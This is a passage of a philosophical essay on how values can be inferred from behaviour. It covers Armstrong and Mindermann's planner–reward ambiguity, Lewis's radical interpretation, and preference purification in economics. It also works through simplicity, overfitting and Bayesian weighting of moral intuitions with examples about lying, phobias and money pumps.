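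The most obvious assumption to add is that people are usually right about their own values when they are calm. If the woman says over breakfast, "I know it's safe, and I wish I could just get on the plane", most people would take this as good evidence that her fear is a distortion. The theorem doesn't forbid this, but her words are part of her policy, and the reversed pair fully explains them as the output of a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. Her words only count against that pair if we assume that calm statements tend to be sincere and accurate. This assumption is reasonable but not perfectly reliable, since people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

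The thinking behind a decision is another kind of evidence about what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house of kings and tens, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. Both desires lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

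Knowing her algorithm could separate them. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* a half, she seems to want Bob. This works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so before a scan can show that the woman's fear distorts her choices, someone has to work out which patterns of activity are beliefs and which are desires.

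### Lewis on charity and naturalness

The philosopher David Lewis had asked what could settle that question. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes and desires. He answers that our ordinary idea of a person contains principles that any correct interpretation must satisfy, at least roughly. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spells out as maximising expected utility. They should also make sense for someone with Karl's history to have, a requirement Lewis calls charity.

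Assuming that a person's choices are reasonable isn't enough to determine what he values, as Lewis (1983) argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Two possible worlds could be alike in everything Karl will ever see or do, while strangers he never hears about live well in the first and in agony in the second. A sensible interpretation of Karl might give the first world a high probability and a high value, and the second a low probability and a low value. If we swap both numbers between the worlds, then under the new interpretation Karl expects the strangers to suffer and is glad of it, but every choice he makes is as reasonable as before. His odd beliefs compensate for his odd desires, much as a reversed planner compensates for reversed values in Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result.

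Lewis uses charity to exclude such interpretations, and thinks that charity depends on a distinction between more and less natural properties. We should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and an even number of weeks of life if they were. Lewis holds that this distinction is objective, and that the problem of interpretation has no solution without it.

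A property can have a short description and still be unnatural. Lewis counts containing whatever phenomenon plays the role of heat as unnatural, because it is easy to say but covers a jumble of different possibilities. "Whatever she does" seems to be a similar jumble, covering catching trains, brushing teeth and dropping keys. So naturalness gives us a reason to reject the greedy pair, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't. But being far from one's sister is as natural a thing to want as being near her, so only charity can exclude the reversed pair.

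Charity requires someone to judge what it makes sense to want. Lewis imagines a critic objecting that this judgement is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The reply is fair, but opinions differ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three charitable people whose own desires and evidence differ would interpret the same person in three ways. Someone who loves flying will tend to see the woman's fear as an obstacle, while someone who dreads it will tend to see a good reason to take the train.

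Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that interpretation based on decision theory either doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the physical facts don't supply. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, thinks critics often treat Lewis's theory as more demanding than it is. On Elliott's reading, Lewis only expects people to be rational *enough*, so they can still make mistakes. The woman can then have a phobia and still have definite desires, though this doesn't tell us whether one of them is to avoid planes.

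Lewis thought some cases have no single answer. When no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, several compromises may do equally well, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. A phobia could easily be another. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He said that proof of such a case would only convince him that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

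### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same problem when they want to give people what they prefer but people's choices conflict. In a well-known experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

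Many behavioural economists treat such conflicts as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor assumes that the patient overreacts to losses and misjudges probabilities in certain ways, removes these effects, and acts on the preferences that remain. This method fixes the planner in advance and solves for the reward function. It works only if the patient's strong feelings about losses are a bias, which the doctor can't learn from the survey.

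Infante and colleagues object that this approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, enormous intelligence and complete self-control. If the reasons for cake and fruit don't settle which is better, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front. If we insist that a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking that Joe never had in any good sense.

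They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made one, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's feelings. The fear of flying is a harder case. With complete self-control, the woman could make herself board the plane, but she would be just as afraid, so she would still have to decide whether the flight was worth two hours of terror.

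*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to the coherence of a person's attitudes rather than to a hidden process of perfect reasoning. This avoids the dubious psychology, but several coherent versions of a person's feelings may be equally close to the feelings they actually have, as with the circle of plans for a free Saturday.

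Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for a person without appealing to hidden preferences. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict because of something like the wording of a question or the time of day, they leave the ranking open. The only correction they allow is to discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from a brain scan, a simple test of knowledge, or the person's own report that they overlooked something.

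If the woman believes that one flight in a hundred crashes, Bernheim and Rangel would have grounds to discard her choice of the train. If she knows the odds and takes the train every time, their method ranks the train above flying. If she books a flight every October and cancels it every December, the method gives no ranking unless there is evidence against one of the two decisions.

An anxiety attack can feel terrible and also impair someone's judgement. Bernheim and Rangel say that we should predict what someone with sound judgement would choose if they were going to feel that bad. They say we shouldn't replace the sufferer's choices with those of a calm person, because a calm person wouldn't have the terrible feelings.

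For the woman, this means counting the terror against flying and correcting only her beliefs about the risk. Suppose that seeing her sister is worth 10 points. Subtract 4 for the train journey, or 1 for the flight and another 5 for the terror. The train scores 6 and the plane 4, so she should take the train even if she knows that planes are safe. If treatment cut the terror to 1, the plane would score 8, which is 2 more than the train. The treatment would be worth having if its drawbacks came to less than 2 points for each trip she expects to make.

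Part of her fear could remain unexplained. Suppose she accepts the odds, and a doctor offers her a harmless pill that would let her sleep the whole way from her home to her sister's. If she still refuses to fly, neither terror nor a false belief explains her refusal, and she has to decide for herself whether she values it or would like to be rid of it.

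## Simplicity as evidence of moral truth

Preferring simple descriptions, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, didn't separate what people value from the mistakes they make. But a moral realist may want simplicity for another purpose. If there are moral facts, people's intuitions about them can be wrong, and a simple principle that fits most intuitions may be closer to the truth than a complicated one that fits them all. Realists could answer Dai's second question by saying that simplicity should count because it is evidence of moral truth.

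Scientists face a similar choice when they draw a curve through measurements. Suppose a student hangs weights on a spring that stretches by exactly 1 centimetre per weight. She records stretches of 0, 1, 2 and 4 centimetres for zero, one, two and three weights, having misread the last. The curve $y=x+\tfrac16x(x-1)(x-2)$ passes through all four points, while the least-squares straight line misses every one. But for six weights the curve predicts a stretch of 26 centimetres and the line predicts 7.6, when the spring will really stretch by 6. The curve overfits, meaning it follows the errors in the data as well as the pattern.

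In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) compares choosing a moral principle to fitting a curve to data, with intuitions about particular cases as the data points. He scores a principle by multiplying its likelihood by its prior. The likelihood is how probable a person's intuitions would be if the principle were true, allowing for some errors. The prior is how plausible the principle was before considering those intuitions, and it usually favours simple principles. If the errors are large, a small bend in the pattern could easily result from them, so the more error someone expects, the more they should prefer the simpler principle.

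Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, says Hanson's idea is more than an analogy, because intuitions are a kind of data. One objection is that moral philosophy, unlike science, doesn't rest on observation. Beckstead replies that the same reasoning works in mathematics. Someone who can't prove a theorem about all functions can still test it on many of them, and how confident they should become depends on how often their tests give wrong results.

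### Ten lies

Suppose a woman considers ten lies and has a clear feeling about whether each was wrong. Eight of her feelings fit the simple principle that a lie is wrong if it leaves someone worse off and fine otherwise. The two exceptions are a lie telling a dying man that his football team had won and a lie telling a child that her great-grandfather was a war hero. Neither left anyone worse off, but both feel wrong to the woman. A more complex principle, which adds that people must never lie to the dying or about the dead, fits all ten feelings.

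Say that she began by thinking the simple principle ten times as likely as the complex one, and that each feeling has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others. If the simple principle is true, eight of her feelings are right and two are wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^8e^2$. If the complex principle is true, all ten are right, which has probability $(1-e)^{10}$. The odds in favour of the simple principle are now

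$$10\times\frac{(1-e)^8e^2}{(1-e)^{10}}=10\times\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^2.$$

The eight cases on which the principles agree don't affect the odds. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the odds in favour of the simple principle are about 0.12 to 1, so the complex principle is roughly eight times as likely. With an error rate of 30 per cent, the odds are about 1.8 to 1, so the simple principle is more likely. The two are equally likely at an error rate of about 24 per cent. At 50 per cent, her feelings are no more reliable than coin tosses, and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

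Beckstead gives three reasons for thinking the error rate is high, though he doesn't put a figure on it. People in the past confidently approved of slavery and other practices that now seem appalling, and philosophers did little better (Aristotle endorsed slavery). Psychologists have found many biases in judgement. And some of our deepest moral convictions contradict one another, so they can't all be true. He thinks someone who had underestimated these problems might move a long way towards act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Hanson is more cautious, and says that expecting more error might lead someone to utilitarianism but need not.

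This evidence shows that moral error is common, but not that the woman's feelings about lying are wrong more than 24 per cent of the time. Many of the historical errors were about whose interests count, and people who were badly wrong about that may still have judged fairly reliably when to tell a friend the truth.

### Overfitting in philosophy

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) argues that philosophers habitually overfit. His main example is the attempt to define knowledge. Philosophers once defined it as justified true belief, but someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief and doesn't seem to know the time. For decades, philosophers added clauses to deal with such cases and others found new counterexamples, so the definitions kept changing and growing longer. Williamson compares this to Ptolemaic astronomers adding epicycles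 whenever the planets strayed from their predicted paths.

A large set of intuitions almost certainly contains some mistakes, even if each one is probably right. If fifty intuitions each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is about half of one per cent. A theory made to match them all will include the mistakes. A theory with fewer adjustable parts can't be adjusted to fit every case, so a mistaken intuition is more likely to stand out.

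Williamson wants philosophers to give somewhat more weight to a theory's simplicity and to its strength, meaning how informative it is. But he doesn't let them dismiss a counterexample just because the theory is simple. He says they should identify the mental shortcut that produced the mistaken intuition, find independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads people to the wrong answer in this case. He doesn't think anyone has done this for the stopped clock and similar cases, and he has several other reasons for rejecting the old definition of knowledge.

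Powers's *Moral Overfitting* applies the worry to ethics. It distinguishes moral laws, which help make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict whether acts are right or wrong and can be useful even if they are partly false. Overfitted models contain ad hoc clauses, can accommodate almost anything, predict badly and don't help us notice bad data. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant accepted the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers describes the result as a model with an extra clause that fits what people around Kant found normal, but doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. Without the clause, the principle conflicts with the customs of the time, which was a reason to doubt them.

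Powers is less keen on simplicity than Williamson, and would use it only to break ties between models that are otherwise equally good. A more complex model may explain more, and nobody can check a moral prediction by observation, as a forecaster can check whether it is cloudy. Powers would instead be more selective about the cases a model is applied to. In the best-known trolley cases, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it towards one person or by pushing one person in front of it. The simple rule "harm one to save many" generates both cases. In Frances Kamm's Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and turning the trolley kills someone, but the tractor stops because that person is hit. Powers suggests that if a model gives a bad-seeming answer here, the mistake may have been to apply it to tractor cases at all.

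This remedy can be as ad hoc as the exceptions it replaces. The woman could say that her principle covers only lies told to healthy people about the living. That would exclude her two awkward cases without any evidence that her feelings about them were wrong. Powers admits that some cases that fail the test may be very important.

### Errors with a common cause

The calculation about lying assumed that errors are independent, but both of the woman's awkward cases involve death. Perhaps death makes her uneasy, and the unease makes harmless things seem wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this unease has misled her in both cases, and that otherwise both feelings are right. Then the two feelings count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are $10\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}$, or about 1.1 to 1, in favour of the simple principle. With the same error rate but independent errors, the odds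 were against it.

Twenty variations on one counterexample may be little better evidence against a theory than one, and the theory is in more trouble if it faces several different *kinds* of counterexample. Beckstead illustrates this with compasses. If a compass is equally likely to be off in either direction, someone can find north by averaging many readings. But if they read it only once and set a second compass to point roughly the same way, averaging thousands of readings from the second compass only recovers that single reading, including its error.

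Hanson looks for errors shared by our intuitions across a whole area of ethics. He distrusts intuitions that arose from historical accident or that conceal a bias towards ourselves or our group. He thinks many of our feelings about health care have both faults, because our ancestors cared for the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies, while believing that they only wanted to help. He would therefore fit principles to our intuitions about other matters and apply those principles to health care. But he acknowledges that there is no widely accepted account of how our health-care behaviour evolved. Applying the principles in this way also assumes that they hold in both areas, so if health really is special, the method will not detect it.

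Shared errors can also favour principles that are too simple. Williamson, in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, describes a mental shortcut in which people add up reasons like weights on a scale, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. There may be a good reason to invite Ann to dinner and a good reason to invite Bob, but if they have just divorced, inviting both could ruin the evening. Someone who relies on this shortcut will find principles that add up reasons more obvious than they should. Expecting systematic error is therefore not enough to favour simplicity, because we also need to know whether the errors favour principles that are too simple or too complex.

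### Why expect moral truth to be simple?

Much of the simple principle's success came from its 10 to 1 head start, which Beckstead doesn't defend. He notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a good standard for moral theories, and he leaves the question open. He concludes that people who expect more error should rely more on their priors, which helps simple principles only if those priors already favour them.

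One defence is that there are many more complex principles than simple ones. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that her simple principle is right about all ten lies and that it is wrong about exactly two of them. There are 45 possible pairs, so if she has no reason to favour any pair, each complex principle starts with 1/45 of the simple one's probability. If her feelings have an error rate of 0.1, the odds of the simple principle against the one that fits all her feelings are then 0.56 to 1. If the error rate is 0.3, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the simple principle.

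But some pairs of exceptions make more sense than others. For example, a rule about the dying and the dead is less arbitrary than one about two unrelated lies. She has also given one simple principle as much probability as 45 rivals combined. Someone who expects morality to be messy would refuse to do that, and the number of rivals gives them no reason to change their mind.

Williamson also draws on work by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who argue that scientists are right to prefer simple theories partly because such theories are less prone to overfitting. A simple theory can therefore predict better even when the truth isn't simple. If the spring's real behaviour were slightly curved, a straight line might still predict it better than a complicated curve drawn through a few bad measurements.

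New measurements can show whether a simple scientific theory predicts better, but in ethics the new data are more intuitions. If the simple principle correctly predicts how the woman will feel about an eleventh lie, it describes her feelings well, but this supports the truth of the principle only if her feelings are a guide to the truth. An error that affects all her intuitions would also affect her intuition about the eleventh lie. So the argument from prediction is weaker in ethics than in physics, at least for a realist.

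### Strong intuitions

We can use the same arithmetic to decide how much weight simplicity should get against a strong intuition. An intuition with error rate $e$ shifts the odds by a factor of $(1-e)/e$ towards a principle that matches it and away from one that doesn't. That factor is 9 for an error rate of 0.1, and about 2.3 for an error rate of 0.3. In the original example, the two extra clauses reduced the complex principle's odds by a factor of 10, or about 3.2 each. A clause is worth adding if the intuition it saves raises the odds by a larger factor than the clause reduces them, so these clauses are worth adding at the lower error rate but not at the higher one.

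A single conflicting intuition with an error rate of one in a thousand would turn odds of 10 to 1 for the simple principle into odds of about 100 to 1 against it. But a strong intuition may not be reliable. Beckstead cites a study in which people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to factual questions, and about 46 per cent of the answers fell outside those ranges. We can't look up the answers to moral questions as the researchers could for factual ones, so we have no direct way to find out how often a feeling of moral certainty is right.

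Some counterexamples are still strong enough to justify rejecting a theory. Average utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers terribly, and a larger one with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. The average is higher in the larger hell, so average utilitarians have to call it better. Beckstead thinks this is a very strong reason to reject average utilitarianism. People who liked the theory were probably thinking about happy lives and hadn't considered cases like this, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

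### Elegance and beauty

Dai asked about simplicity and elegance together, but a principle can be simple without being elegant. A principle is elegant when one idea accounts for things that seemed unrelated. "Nothing is wrong" is about as simple as a moral principle can be, but it isn't elegant, because it explains none of our moral intuitions. The woman might notice that neither the dying man nor the dead great-grandfather will ever be able to correct a lie. If she replaces her two extra clauses with a single rule against lying to or about people who can't correct the lie, her principle still matches all ten feelings and no longer looks like a list of exceptions.

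Bryson (2017) argues in *The Beauty of Understanding* that judging a theory to be simple is a way of judging it to be beautiful. These judgements aren't arbitrary, but philosophers have no rule for making them, and Bryson calls them "unprincipled, yet genuine". Bryson says the same about the coherence that people look for in reflective equilibrium, the state they reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until the two agree.

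Williamson's work offers some support for this. Scientists often measure complexity by counting the numbers they can adjust to fit the data. A wave has three (its height, frequency and starting point), and a cubic curve has four. But a wave that oscillates fast enough can match data that also fit a cubic perfectly. Scientists would find it bizarre to prefer the wave without some reason to expect waves, so they must be using some judgement beyond counting.

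Bryson concludes that judgements of beauty are a justified part of evaluating theories because they play a fundamental role in guiding that evaluation. But even if we can't do without such judgements, they may not lead us to the truth. If someone finds beauty in the rule about people who can't correct a lie, that is one more intuition, and it can be wrong like the others. And if Bryson is right, they shouldn't count simplicity and beauty as separate points in the rule's favour, since they would be counting much the same judgement twice.

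### Simple in which terms?

A principle's length, like a program's, depends on the language it is written in. "Less pain" takes two words in everyday English, but physics has no term for pain. A physicist restating the principle would have to specify which arrangements of particles are painful in people, dogs and perhaps crabs, and nobody knows how to do that, even at enormous length. "Less heat" is a silly thing to value, but it is about equally short in both vocabularies, so in physics terms it is far simpler than "less pain".

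A few extra symbols can greatly change a principle's prior odds. Suppose someone halves those odds for every extra binary digit needed to state the principle. If a change of vocabulary adds ten digits to one principle and none to its rival, the first principle's odds fall by a factor of 1,024, so odds of 10 to 1 in its favour become about 100 to 1 against.

The ranking doesn't always change. Both principles about lying use the ideas of a lie and of leaving someone worse off, so spelling out those ideas lengthens both by the same amount, and the complex principle is still longer because of its extra clauses. The ranking is more likely to change when two principles share little vocabulary.

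A medieval physician might have had to choose between the rules "keep patients' humours in balance" and "relieve their pain". Both are short in an ontology that contains humours. In a modern ontology, the pain rule is still short, but a rule that covers exactly what the physician counted as imbalance needs a long list of fevers, moods and digestive troubles with little in common. Replacing that list with "keep patients healthy" would shorten the rule but change what it requires.

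We could let a moral principle use any concept that we already need to explain the world, without adding to the principle's complexity. Then we wouldn't have to define everything in the terms of physics. Doctors and psychologists need the concept of pain, so "less pain" would still count as simple. This approach fits well with Williamson's view that simplicity matters in geology and biology as much as in fundamental physics. But a principle's simplicity would then depend on our current theories, and a principle can become less simple when a theory goes out of date. For example, referring to the balance of the humours would have added no complexity in 1300, when physicians used the concept to explain illness, but it would today.

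## Simplicity when there is no moral truth to find

If there are no moral facts, simplicity can't be evidence of them. An anti-realist who gives up a firm intuition for a simpler principle therefore needs some other reason. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao (2024) doubts that there is a good one.

Zhao criticises what he calls radical moral theorising. Radical theorists start from the judgements people already make and look for a few basic principles to explain them. They care so much about consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth that they will accept a theory that contradicts many of those judgements. Utilitarianism is the standard example. A more cautious theorist would keep a long list of separate duties because it fits people's judgements better.

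Zhao argues that revising judgements for the sake of simplicity needs a justification. The most natural one, he says, is that simple, deep theories are more likely to be true, but only someone who believes in moral truths can use it. He argues that the alternatives he considers all fail, and concludes that radical theorising is probably unjustified if anti-realism is correct.

Zhao uses "realism" broadly, to include views on which moral truths depend on people's minds, so his conclusion applies to error theorists and to non-cognitivists, whose view is close to Jack's. Someone who thinks that moral truth is whatever they would accept after enough reflection counts as a realist for Zhao. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Why Should Ethical Anti-Realists Do Ethics?*, doubts that such a person is engaged in a normal kind of inquiry, because they would be right by definition wherever their thinking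 ended up, even at "maximize bricks".

### The argument from truth

Few people would deny the first premise, since it is odd to throw away data for a tidier theory without a reason. For the second, Zhao borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober. When two students hand in identical essays, we suspect they worked together, because the match would otherwise be a very unlikely coincidence. Zhao thinks a shared explanation of why various acts are wrong similarly avoids a coincidence.

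Suppose ten kinds of act seem wrong, such as injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. If each falls under its own duty, which might or might not have existed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong, and only one matches our judgements. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and 50 features are candidates, there are at most 50 patterns. The pattern we find is then about 20 times as probable on the single-feature theory as on the theory of separate duties.

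This calculation assumes that a pluralist, who believes in many separate duties, should have given each duty a 50 per cent chance. A pluralist who gave each a 90 per cent chance would give the whole pattern a probability of about 35 per cent, against 2 per cent on the single-feature theory. But unless their reason for the 90 per cent is independent of the intuitions, they are counting the same evidence twice. If the reason is that all ten acts hurt someone, they have nearly conceded that hurting people is the common feature. So the argument has some force, but how much depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to set.

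Even a realist needn't accept radical theorising. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties were self-evident, and he listed several. Michael Huemer, also a realist, thinks many intuitions are products of bias and favours large revisions. Zhao traces the disagreement to how far each trusts intuitions.

Quasi-realists challenge the third premise. They are non-cognitivists who hold that "it is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "stealing is wrong", so they can talk about moral truth without believing in moral facts. Perhaps they can also talk about moral probabilities and run the same calculation. Zhao replies that attitudes such as disapproval don't seem to have the right structure to stand in for probabilities. Disapproval varies in strength, but its strength already represents how *wrong* an act seems. It can't also represent confidence, because someone can be very confident that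 taking a pen from work is slightly wrong. Nicholas Makins suggests that confidence is a lack of ambivalence, but quasi-realists would still have to explain how ambivalent a person is about one moral claim given another, and why ambivalence should obey the laws of probability.

Zhao admits that quasi-realists might manage this. They need some such account anyway, because people say things like "I'm fairly sure that eating meat is wrong". If quasi-realists can't make sense of that, they have a more serious problem than losing an argument for simplicity.

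Any anti-realist can also look for the truth about their own values. Jack thought that moral theory should describe the part of a person's utility function that deals with morality. Feelings are noisy evidence about that part, as the dog's owner found in the vet's waiting room, and a simple description could smooth out the noise. This would justify ignoring a passing mood, but not a feeling that returns every time, because stable feelings are part of what the description is meant to capture. Jack also expected an accurate description to be messy, since there is no reason to expect evolution and culture to have made our moral feelings tidy.

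### What a simple model is for

When Dai asked whether simplicity should count, Jack replied that what makes a model good depends on what someone wants it for. If they mainly want accuracy, the model should fit their feelings as closely as possible. But the most accurate model may take too long to run on their hardware, in which case they might prefer a simpler one.

Zhao has three objections to practical defences of this kind. First, convenience seems the wrong kind of reason for a moral belief, since nobody could defend killing one person to save five by saying that the theory behind it is easy to use. Second, anti-realists have no common measure for weighing convenience against fit, whereas realists can measure both by how likely they make a theory to be true. Third, ordinary moral judgement is already convenient, since people judge most everyday cases quickly and easily, while a utilitarian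 would have to work out the consequences of every option.

The point about everyday judgement is a good one when people make their own decisions, but weaker when they want someone else to decide for them, because they can't hand over their intuitions. Suppose a woman who is going abroad asks her nephew to choose which charity gets her donation each month. With a forty-page guide to her values, he would make the same choice as her 95 per cent of the time, but using it would take £100 worth of his time each month. With a one-page guide, he would make the same choice 85 per cent of the time and use £5 worth. If she would pay £400 to avoid a wrong choice, the long guide costs 0.05 × £400 + £100 = £120 a month, and the short one costs 0.15 × £400 + £5 = £65. If she would pay £4,000, the costs are £300 and £605, so the long guide is better.

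Once she knows what the guide is for, she can weigh convenience against fit. But convenience is the wrong sort of reason to change her values. The short guide will lead to the wrong choice in 15 per cent of months, and its shortness is no reason to think those choices are right. Jack's answer gives her a reason to *use* a simple model, but her values stay as complicated as before.

In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann gives simplicity a similar role. On the view Baumann explores, accepting a moral theory means believing its verdicts about which acts are right without believing its explanation of why. Simplicity is then a reason to use a theory, much as engineers use Newton's physics although they know it is strictly false. Baumann cites Jussi Suikkanen, who suggests using consequentialism for climate policy, where outcomes are large and uncertain, and contractualism for broken promises.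 Contractualism is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen thinks either theory can in principle account for the other's verdicts, so we can use whichever is more convenient without giving up any verdict.

Jack allowed that someone might care more about obeying a simple, elegant code than about their own moral feelings, perhaps because those feelings are weak. He regarded that choice as itself a moral judgement, on which people will differ because their temperaments differ. He added that elegance seems less important once we realise that we are describing what we value rather than discovering facts.

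Zhao considers a defence like this from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that moral judgements are about what *other* people should do. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one member shouldn't insist on a film. Similarly, people who like tidy theories shouldn't condemn others for failing to kill one to save five just because of that liking. The objection is weaker against someone who only wants to order their own choices. It may also rule out too much. On an anti-realist view, every moral judgement rests on attitudes that others may not share, so by Zhao's reasoning an early opponent of bear-baiting would have had to give way to neighbours who enjoyed it.

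Fairness might provide a moral reason for simplicity. Shelly Kagan argues against "dangling" distinctions, those that no more general distinction explains. A rule based on skin colour might match a slaveholder's intuitions perfectly and still be arbitrary. Removing every dangling distinction would leave a much simpler morality. But Zhao points out that most people are happy to treat friends differently from strangers without any deeper explanation. They also think that drowning a man is far worse than letting him drown, and many would rather keep that judgement than accept a general ban on dangling distinctions. Explanations have to stop somewhere, so every theory contains at least one distinction that dangles. Zhao accepts that people may drop a particular distinction when they notice it and don't endorse it, but he thinks this leads to local repairs rather than a new morality.

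### Following intuition case by case

Carlsmith asks why, if there is no moral truth, we shouldn't just do whatever seems right in each case, without following principles. This policy fits a person's intuitions perfectly. He considers three objections to it.

One objection is that slaveholders could have said the same thing. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but notes that anti-realists first have to explain what it means for the slaveholders' intuitions to be wrong, and why looking for principles would correct them. A slaveholder could have organised his intuitions into a tidy defence of slavery.

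On this view, there is no moral truth for the policy to get right or wrong. This is a reply to another objection, that the policy has no short description and so resembles a curve that overfits its data.

The remaining objection is that the policy doesn't help when people have no intuition about a case. Carlsmith thinks this objection has some merit, but replies that people usually have some intuition. They can worry about the other cases if those come up, and many of the cases philosophers discuss never will.

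New cases do come up, though. A couple deciding whether to screen their embryos, for example, may have no clear intuition to follow. A principle they already accept could help. They don't need a complete theory, because they can also compare their case with a more familiar one. DeGrazia argues in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm* (2023) that ethicists can argue successfully without any ethical theory, and that the most powerful arguments rarely appeal to one.

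Simple rules are also easier to share. *designing the moral domain* argues that people must be able to teach an ethical system, so it has to be fairly simple. People can also check more easily whether others are keeping a simple rule. For instance, five housemates might agree that whoever finishes the milk buys more. They can do well to adopt this rule even if their feelings about fairness are complicated and conflicting. The rule gives each of them a reason to value keeping the agreement, but not to simplify anything else they value.

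Some anti-realists say they systematise their values because they just like them to be orderly. Carlsmith finds this inadequate. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, so a person who wants to do both has to choose, whether or not they like consistency. But people can have circular preferences. A liking for order might count against these, but it would be one preference among many, and Carlsmith thinks it seems minor compared with suffering and death. It couldn't justify treating consistency as a rule that overrides every other preference.

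### Money pumps

A more popular argument is that people with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. The woman in the earlier example had circular preferences between spending her free Saturday visiting her grandmother, seeing a play and helping at a food bank. Suppose she plans to visit her grandmother, and an acquaintance offers to change her plans for £1 each time.

1. She pays £1 to switch to the food bank, which she prefers to visiting her grandmother.
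2. She pays £1 to switch to the play, which she prefers to the food bank.
3. She pays £1 to switch back to her grandmother, whom she would rather visit than see the play.

She now has her original plan and £3 less, and the acquaintance can start again. This is called a money pump. Philosophers have constructed similar arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so avoiding money pumps might seem a good reason for anyone, realist or not, to have a utility function.

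Carlsmith used to like this argument and now likes it less. If the woman knows which offers are coming, she can pick one plan and stick to it. If she doesn't know, she may lose a little money, but such sequences are rare in real life, and she could probably gain more by practising public speaking. To become consistent, she would also have to stop acting on one of her feelings. If that matters more to her than losing £3, the pump gives her no reason to change. We also can't tell her that she will get more utility by becoming consistent, since she has no utility function until she has decided which feeling to give up.

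Carlsmith gives another argument against circular preferences that doesn't depend on anyone exploiting them. Suppose a man prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. He can have one of two boxes, and a fair coin will decide what is in each. The first holds an apple on heads and a pear on tails. The second holds an orange on heads and grapes on tails. He prefers the first box however the coin lands. Now swap the contents of the second box, so that it holds grapes on heads and an orange on tails. He prefers the second box however the coin lands, although the chance of each fruit is the same as before. He can avoid this conflict by denying that only the chances matter, or that he should take a box he prefers on either result, but giving up either principle is harder to accept than losing a few pounds to someone who exploits his preferences.

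Even if these arguments succeed, they support only consistency. A woman whose ranking of plans has a different exception for every Saturday of the year is as safe from the money pump as one who follows a single principle, provided her preferences on any given Saturday aren't circular.

### Seeing what one's feelings add up to

Carlsmith's own answer, in a second essay, *Seeing more whole* (2023), is that ethics helps people understand what they could be and what they already are, and choose what to be.

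His main example of the first comes from population ethics. Imagine ten people, each with a welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding 10,000 people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living, seems an improvement. Giving all 10,010 people a welfare of 2 then seems another, because it makes everyone equal and raises both the average and the total, which goes from 11,010 to 20,020. But most people would prefer the original ten to this larger, barely happy population. Someone might express each of these preferences on a different day, and on a fourth day say that their preferences never go in a circle, but no one's preferences could fit all four claims. Discovering this doesn't determine which claim to give up, but Carlsmith reports that it made him reconsider them, and that he now likes the levelling step less than he did.

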